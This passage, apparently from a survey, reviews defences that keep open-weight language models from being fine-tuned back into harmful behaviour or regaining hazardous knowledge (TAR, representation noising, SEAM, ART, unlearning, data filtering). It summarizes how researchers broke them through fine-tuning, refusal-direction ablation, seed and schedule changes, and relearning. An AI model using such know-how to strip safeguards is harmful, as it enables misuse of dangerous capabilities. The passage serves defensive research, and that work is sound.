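Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, applies the same approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to keep the model from regaining hazardous knowledge after unlearning. The objective is

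$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A$ is a simulated attack and $A(\theta)$ is the model's weights after it. The first loss is high when the attack has worked. The second is high when the model has become worse at harmless text, or when its activations on that text have moved away from where they were. The two $\lambda$ values set how much ability the developer will give up for resistance.

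TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. It then runs 750 rounds of further training. In each round, it fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 updates, measures the damage at several points, and corrects the original weights. TAR calculates the correction for the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the original ones, because an exact correction would require tracing each weight's effect through the whole attack, which is impractical for a model this size.

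Tamirisa and colleagues also had to change what the defender maximizes. When they maximized the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few simulated updates, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the attacked model gives to token $v$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, so TAR trains the model so that its predictions stay uncertain after the attack. With this objective, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulation.

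On the biology questions of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 updates long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model with only the initial unlearning rose to 61.6%. TAR also kept scores low after the attacks in chemistry (27.1%) and computer security (28.6%). It did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get the TAR model to comply with harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

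The abstract of the 2024 preprint says that attackers cannot remove these safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the abstract of the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), says "hundreds". An appendix to the revised preprint explains that a software library had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks presented their data in orders already used in TAR's training. Once the researchers fixed this, the outcome of 1,000-update attacks varied from run to run, and protection was consistent only up to about 500 updates.

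### Representation noising

Rosati and colleagues proposed another defence in *Representation Noising* (2024). It simulates no attack. Instead, it tries to destroy the information in a model's activations that an attacker would build on. The training minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{harmless}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_\theta\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

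The first two terms keep the model good at harmless text and make it bad at harmful answers. The third measures how far the activations $z_\theta$ for a harmful text $x$ are from random noise, and training shrinks that distance at every layer. If this works, the activations for a harmful request contain nothing that fine-tuning can amplify. In Rosati and colleagues' main tests, a Llama-2-7B chat model with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

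However, an appendix to the paper reports that a stronger attack defeated the defence, and that the result depended heavily on the random seed. With one seed, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data, while with another it failed after a single pass at the same strength. The main results come from one standard seed, not an average over several.

### Small changes that broke both defences

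Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on fine-tuning, then tested TAR and representation noising with a new group. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the models that the two teams had released. They mostly used attacks that the teams said their defences could withstand, but changed small details of the tests.

| What Qi and colleagues changed | TAR: accuracy on hazardous biology | Representation noising: harmful answers |
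|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the developers' figures) | Near chance in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Over 90% refusals |
| Order of the attacker's data, over five runs | Best run above 60% in all three attacks | Worst run about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three attack strengths |
| Standard fine-tuning software | Attacks generally more reliable | About as harmful as the undefended model |
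| How the size of updates varies during the attack | Largely recovered in every run | – |
| Only harmless data | Largely recovered | Largely recovered after 100 examples |
| Prompt format, with no fine-tuning (first TAR model) | From about 25% to over 45% | – |

The first change is the most damaging because an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result. The developers' published figures were within the range Qi and colleagues measured, but a defender needs to know the worst case.

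Qi and colleagues arrived at the change to the update sizes by studying how TAR works. In some attacks on TAR, the gradients, which determine the size and direction of each weight update, became enormous at the very start. They suspect that the resulting updates wreck the model and so stop the attack. A training schedule that stabilizes the first updates removes most of the protection, with no noticeable increase in the computation the attack needs.

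The results with harmless data suggest that neither method had removed the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that the developers had chosen as safe to keep, and the model regained most of its hazardous knowledge. The text could not have restored that knowledge if it had been removed, because the text did not contain it.

Their attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 updates, well within the original claim but twice the 500 for which Tamirisa and colleagues now report consistent protection. The second TAR model, which the developers trained after finding hazardous biology in the text they had meant to preserve, no longer has the weakness to prompt formats. TAR's failure against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, is clearer, because Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that this method largely broke TAR.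 It accounted for two of the 28 attacks in their original biosecurity test, so it barely affected the average.

Representation noising had other problems. About three quarters of the questions in its test set also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The developers' attack software calculated the loss partly on meaningless padding, which made the attack weaker than it should have been.

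### What TAR costs in ability

Tamirisa and colleagues measured ability mainly with MMLU, and reported that TAR lowered MMLU scores by 10.6 points on average across the three hazardous subjects. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the second TAR biosecurity model. Its MMLU score was 55.0%, down from 65.7% for the original model, but its scores fell further in school mathematics, from 74.4% to 4.8%, and in programming, from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

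The TAR model had also become less safe in other ways. It gave seriously harmful answers to 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the original model. Protecting one kind of knowledge had apparently weakened the model's general tendency to refuse.

TAR still allows some ordinary fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity model on economics text, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they found that when TAR stops an attack, it leaves the model with poor general ability, so a user whose legitimate dataset contains a little hazardous text could ruin the model by accident.

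### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers, which the comparison of ablation defences included, also change a model's activations on harmful text. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the version they tested as pushing those activations to be at right angles to what they were in the original model. In symbols, with $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations of the new model and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ for those of the original, training brings

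$$\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)=\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot h_{\theta_0}(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert}$$

down to zero for harmful $x$. A request that would have set off a harmful answer then no longer produces the activations that lead to one.

Circuit breakers work well against jailbreaks and barely reduce conversation quality, which was rated 8.0, compared with 8.1 for the original model. But in Tamirisa and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, harmful requests succeeded more often against circuit breakers (84.8%) than against the ordinary model (72.5%). Tamirisa and colleagues developed a rival method, which may have biased the tests, but the gap is wide. The training objective for circuit breakers doesn't constrain how the model behaves after its weights change, so there is little reason to expect the protection to survive fine-tuning.

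Latent adversarial training makes the model practise under disturbance. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that does the most harm, and training then teaches the model to answer safely in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\delta)\Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model answers unsafely, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Yu and colleagues' training under ablation is similar, but its disturbance is always the removal of the refusal direction. Fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations, so a model trained under such shifts might resist fine-tuning better.

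Huang and colleagues used this reasoning to build a defence called Vaccine, which trains the model to keep its safe answers when its activations drift as they would under harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Vaccine on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. It cut the success rate of a fine-tuning attack from 76.6% to 56.8%. Of the five existing defences in that test, only TAR did better.

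### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

The defences described so far try to keep an attacker from making progress. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which lets the attacker make progress but causes the model to lose general ability as a result. SEAM uses the gradients of two losses, one for harmful answers and one for useful text. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, and training lowers a loss by moving the weights in the direction opposite to its gradient. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers, $g_h$, points away from the gradient for useful text, $g_u$. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at useful text.

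Suppose a model has only two weights, and a step subtracts $0.1\,g$ from them, where $g$ is the gradient. The step changes any loss by about $-0.1$ times the dot product of $g$ and that loss's gradient.

| | Ordinary model | Model with SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for harmful answers, $g_h$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient for useful text, $g_u$ | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Cosine between them | 0.8 | −0.8 |
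| Harmful loss after one step on harmful data | falls by 0.5 | falls by 0.5 |
| Useful loss after the same step | falls by 0.4 | rises by 0.4 |

Harmful fine-tuning slightly improves the ordinary model on useful text. With SEAM, the model learns the harmful task just as fast but loses useful ability at almost the same rate. The attacker's obvious response is to train on harmful and useful data at once. The two SEAM gradients add up to (1, −1), and a step along that sum lowers each loss by 0.1. The attacker still makes progress without damaging the model, but only a fifth as fast. If the gradients were exact opposites of equal length, they would cancel and the attacker would make no progress. In a real model the gradients change after every step, so the example describes only the start of an attack.

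The full objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log \ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)+\beta\,\cos(g_h,g_u)$$

The first part moves the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The second trains it to refuse, and the third trains the gradients to point in opposite directions by minimizing the cosine between them. Doing this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. Even with this estimate, training takes about three times as long as without the third part.

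In tests on Llama-2-7B, SEAM hardly affected ordinary use. The average score on four tests of general ability fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model remained easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks. The table shows the results of training SEAM on seven categories of harm and then attacking with the remaining categories. The harmfulness score is an automatic classifier's average rating from 0 to 100.

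| Strength of attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6% | 3.8 | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

Strong attacks destroyed the model's general ability, as Wang and colleagues intended. But the weakest attack narrowly succeeded by their own criterion, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30%. When they removed the cosine term from the training, attacks no longer damaged general ability, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

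Wang and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into harmless ones. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, while SEAM's rose to only 9.5. Neither model lost ability, which fits the example above, in which training on mixed data continues, but slowly.

Kuo and colleagues got a very different result from a similar attack. They applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a different training dataset, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of harmful requests, hardly fewer than the 76.6% without any defence. Kuo and colleagues went through the attack data 20 times and also used a different model and judge from Wang and colleagues, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. But SEAM's protection against mixed data does not carry over to every reasonable setting. Wang and colleagues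 say that further work could study attacks that pursue a harmful goal while preserving the model's abilities.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM assume that an attacker has to train the model. Kuo and colleagues pointed out that the model already has most of the knowledge an attacker wants, so they removed its refusal direction instead of training it. They did this one layer at a time and at three strengths, which gave 96 altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any version gave a harmful answer.

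| Set of harmful requests | No defence, before and after ablation | SEAM, before and after | TAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. Its objective concerns the path that training takes through the weights, which ablation doesn't follow.

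Taking the best of 96 attempts makes the attack look stronger than any single edit, but an attacker with enough time can also try all 96. A smaller search, using ten versions chosen in advance on other requests, still let ablation succeed against SEAM on 70 to 96% of requests across the three sets. Supplying the opening words of an answer was a much weaker attack on these 8B models. It raised the success rate against SEAM to between 6 and 10%, though the rate reached 34% on a small Qwen model with SEAM.

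TAR looks considerably stronger here, but its figures are unreliable. Another table in the paper gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what should be the same attack. In a later comparison with a different judge model, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests, not 26%. TAR also reduced general capability the most again, with an MMLU score of 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model answering all requests worse.

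### Adding ablation to the training

Kuo and colleagues' remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), treats ablation as TAR treats fine-tuning. During training, it tries removing the refusal direction at each layer and picks the layer where this does the most to make harmful answers likely. With $\tilde\theta$ for the weights after that edit, it minimizes

$$-\gamma_1\log \ell_{\text{harmful}}(\tilde\theta)+\gamma_2\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)$$

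The first term makes the ablated model bad at producing harmful answers, and the second keeps the ordinary model refusing. The $\gamma$ values set the balance between the two terms. A developer can apply ART to an ordinary model or add it to another defence.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with | Fine-tuning succeeds | Refusal ablation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| Representation noising | 75.8% | 87.0% |
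| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The gain is modest. ART alone lowered the success of ablation by a third and did not help against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it helped against both attacks, but ablation still succeeded on two thirds of requests. On the small Gemma-3-1B, ART cut ablation's success from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

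The table also partly vindicates TAR, which lowered the success of fine-tuning by 26 points in this outside test, more than any other single defence. Representation noising had almost no effect.

### Whether the problem is tractable

Tamirisa and colleagues take TAR as evidence that researchers can solve the problem step by step, by finding attacks that break a defence and adding them to the training. An early version of TAR failed against an attack that trained the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology. Adding that attack to TAR's training lowered the model's hazardous biology score after the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and lowered the average across all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Simulating longer attacks also made the protection last longer, so a developer could get more resistance by using more computing power.

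The same experiment also supports the critics, because the attack worked until the developers trained against it, and an attacker will choose one they haven't thought of. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that developers should say which attacks a defence covers and report the worst result over repeated runs, since an average can obscure a single successful attack. Kuo and colleagues' results extend the criticism to attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

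The disagreement is partly about what would count as success. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around any such safeguard, and want to increase the initial effort required. Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may increase it in some cases, and suggest that even a weak defence could help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. There is little evidence that TAR increases the effort for a determined attacker, since the change that defeated it most reliably was a routine adjustment to the training schedule. TAR also makes the model less capable for every user.

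Adding more simulated attacks may not fix this, because the defended models still seem to contain the knowledge attackers want. Training on harmless text restored hazardous biology knowledge in a model defended with TAR, and removing one direction made a model defended with SEAM answer harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open-weight models will require eliminating the harmful knowledge itself.

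## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of training refusal

Undoing refusal training only brings out knowledge that the model already has. If the knowledge isn't in the weights, the attacker has to find accurate text on the subject and train the model on enough of it. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model by unlearning, or keep it out from the start by filtering the training data. Unlearning takes much less compute, but most of the methods that outsiders have tested hide knowledge without deleting it. Filtering has withstood far more fine-tuning.

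### How unlearning works

The method that Li and colleagues published alongside the WMDP test, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is the one that later researchers have attacked most. It needs a set of hazardous texts $x_f$ and a set of harmless texts $x_r$, and minimizes

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activations at a chosen layer, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed throughout training. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term is the penalty on harmless text, weighted by $\alpha$.

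The model could satisfy this objective without removing the facts from its weights, by learning to recognize hazardous topics and scramble its own processing when one comes up. A simpler method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and harmless text well, and it has the same loophole.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed it, the final weights should look the same whichever year is correct. With $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

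$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a relearning test. They unlearn five groups of unrelated facts, fine-tune the model on four of the groups (628 facts) and question it about the fifth (157 facts). Because the facts are independent, the fine-tuning can't teach the model the answers in the fifth group. If the model now gets them right, they were in the weights all along. The result is a recovery rate:

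$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%, for example, the recovery rate is 90%.

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. In one series of runs with RMU, they strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, yet retraining still brought back most of the "forgotten" answers. They also recovered the knowledge from a model that Rosati and colleagues had protected with representation noising.

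When Deeb and Roger instead taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them with unlearning, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and so easier to erase. Testing unlearning on made-up facts may therefore make a method look better than it is, although such facts are convenient because they can't have been in the model's earlier training data.

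The test can prove that a method has failed but not that it has succeeded, because the method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on some facts would then not bring back the others. The test also needs separate facts, so it doesn't apply to a skill such as programming.

### How little it takes to undo

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with refusal-style training. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, and made two more versions. They trained one with negative preference optimization, a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and the other with ordinary preference training to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing earns 25%.

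| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before any attack | After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | After removing directions from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal-style training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

RMU, the method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, was the easiest to reverse. The ten examples came from a collection of harmless text with no overlap with the hazardous material. The attack in the last column involves no training. It works like refusal ablation but removes a separate direction at each layer, which the researchers found by comparing the unlearned model with the original. Apparently RMU had added something like a refusal direction, which suppresses hazardous knowledge that is still in the model.

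RMU did better than refusal-style training on one test, in which Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the activations at intermediate layers. Their accuracy was 31.8% with RMU and 48.2% with refusal-style training. An auditor who looked only at activations could wrongly conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge.

An attacker can recover unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning a model on related text that doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a Llama-2 model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, and it then called the character who campaigns for the house-elves "Emily" instead of Hermione Granger. After they fine-tuned it on passages from the novels that never mention Hermione, it gave her name again. This kind of attack recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier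 unlearning. Fine-tuning on public medical articles had a similar effect on models that had unlearned hazardous biology.

Some unlearning failures don't require tampering. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated data almost fully restored performance. In later red-teaming, 16 updates were enough to reverse leading unlearning methods.

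### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If an unlearned model behaves correctly but still has the knowledge in its weights, a developer could copy the behaviour and throw the weights away. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, do this by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). For each token, the training minimizes

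$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}})=\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

which is zero when the two models give every possible next token $v$ the same probability.

Their first experiment shows why the starting weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights, until both behaved almost exactly like the teacher, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned the students on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, but the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. Two models with nearly identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can restore a lost ability, and testing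 their outputs alone would not reveal the difference.

In practice a developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models instead. Distilling these into random weights made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The drawback is that the developer has to train a whole new model. A cheaper variant called UNDO only damages the unlearned weights before distillation repairs them:

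$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is its scale. With $\alpha=0.6$, for instance, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. More damage makes the knowledge harder to restore, but repairing the model then takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60 to 80% of the computing power, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

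Those figures come from small models that were made to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made the WMDP subjects harder to relearn but lowered the model's MMLU score by about five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in pretraining. A large developer could afford to distil on more text. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and could run unlearning first at little extra cost.

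Developers could also use interpretability to find the parts of a model that hold the dangerous knowledge and edit them directly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite half a dozen such methods in *Deep Ignorance* but consider existing unlearning techniques in general vulnerable to attack and prone to serious side effects. Attackers can use the same tools. Łucki and colleagues located the 0.9% of weights most responsible for RMU's effect, and deleting them raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%.

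### "Deep Ignorance": filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch without the hazardous text, which is the more expensive approach. They focused on biology, used the WMDP benchmark to measure the models' hazardous knowledge, and published the filter's design and results in detail that companies rarely provide.

The filter has two stages because running a classifier on every document would be slow. The first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, pass without further review. In the second stage, a small language model estimates whether each remaining document contains hazardous material or only ordinary biology. This classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the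 main model.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then 50 billion with more instructional and specialist material. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, 8 to 9% of documents. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the first phase but used both the blocklist and the classifier in the second, where filtering removed about 5%. Most of the filtering behind the published results therefore used the blocklist alone, which also removes harmless biology.

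For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breakers, alone or combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and damages general ability.

They also had to fix the test. A model that always chooses the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, well above chance, without knowing any biology. They kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they never show the tested model the options together and instead measure the probability it assigns to each one. The shortcut makes some of Łucki and colleagues' results less certain, since a score of 45% after an attack might reflect better guessing, but guessing can't easily explain RMU's return to 62% or more.

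Before any attack, the filtered models scored at chance on the second version of the test. On the multiple-choice version, they showed slightly more dangerous knowledge than models with circuit breakers, but much less than the unfiltered model. Filtering had no noticeable effect on general ability, which the researchers measured with the non-biology parts of MMLU and tests of reading and common sense.

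The main attack fine-tuned each model on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted it throughout, more than ten times longer than the best defences added after training, although a later rescaling experiment raises doubts about how durable this protection is. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, the same kind of training that had exposed the weakness of unlearning, quickly disabled circuit breakers. It did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if that knowledge is absent.

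O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 updates cost an attacker little, but they expect obtaining the training text to be the larger obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made research collection. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would have to assemble it, which might take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars. The models are small by current standards and have no chat training, so the results don't establish how a much larger filtered model would behave.

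### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. A person could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search tool. The loss of protection may be smaller than this suggests, because someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, but a model might still explain or combine what it finds.

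Circuit breakers help with this weakness. Models with circuit breakers answered poorly even when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to direct manipulation of its activations. But every combination failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text, presumably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breakers and the prompt supplies the missing knowledge.

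O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training of filtered models. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. They hoped this would make the correct information harder to train into a model than if it had simply never seen the topic. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

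### Filtering in later work

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) improved on filtering alone by also suppressing a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the main data, then interrupted ordinary training at intervals to push the model's predictions on medical text in the wrong direction. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. The trade-off between resistance and performance on other text also improved as models got larger. Medicine was only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, but the result suggests that models can be made more resistant than filtering alone makes them.

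Filtering also affects models that learn from protein sequences. Developers typically release these models with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

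### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering pretraining data does little against tendencies such as toxicity, and can even backfire. O'Brien and colleagues review work by Maini and colleagues and by another group, which found that safety-trained models were sometimes easier to jailbreak when less of their pretraining data was toxic. Some researchers concluded that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

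O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for removing attitudes. A model needs no particular fact to be rude or willing to help with a crime, and it can pick up these habits from many ordinary documents. The details of a laboratory procedure are precise and appear in few documents, so a model trained without those documents has no other way to learn the procedure. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far. The breadth of the filtered topic may also matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that filtering gives less durable protection when the target is a niche topic within a science, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

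A model might also develop a dangerous capability from harmless material that the filter lets through. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Even if a developer checks that certain documents are gone, they can't predict with confidence what the model will be unable to do.

Filtering is hardest when the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same. Someone who can find a flaw in a program can fix it or exploit it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A company that runs its own model can partly avoid choosing between removing such a skill and keeping it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully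 capable one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues propose using a single filtered model and giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, which would turn the model's ability to use supplied text into an advantage. Neither arrangement works for a fully capable model whose weights anyone can download.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this overlap when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly three trillion parameters, in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model improving steadily at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

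Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model known flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counting how often it produced a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
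| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because a model can learn much of what an exploit requires from general programming practice. Timing may also have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came too late to affect anything K3 had learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining and chose a subject that is easier to separate from the other knowledge a model needs.

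Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that extend what available models can do in hacking, and it didn't claim to have made the model harmless. The scores also measure the model's ability at release, not its tamper resistance. An attacker could fine-tune the released weights on security tasks, and the comparison doesn't show how much training it would take to regain the missing 9.5 points.

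## What can be proved about how long a safeguard lasts

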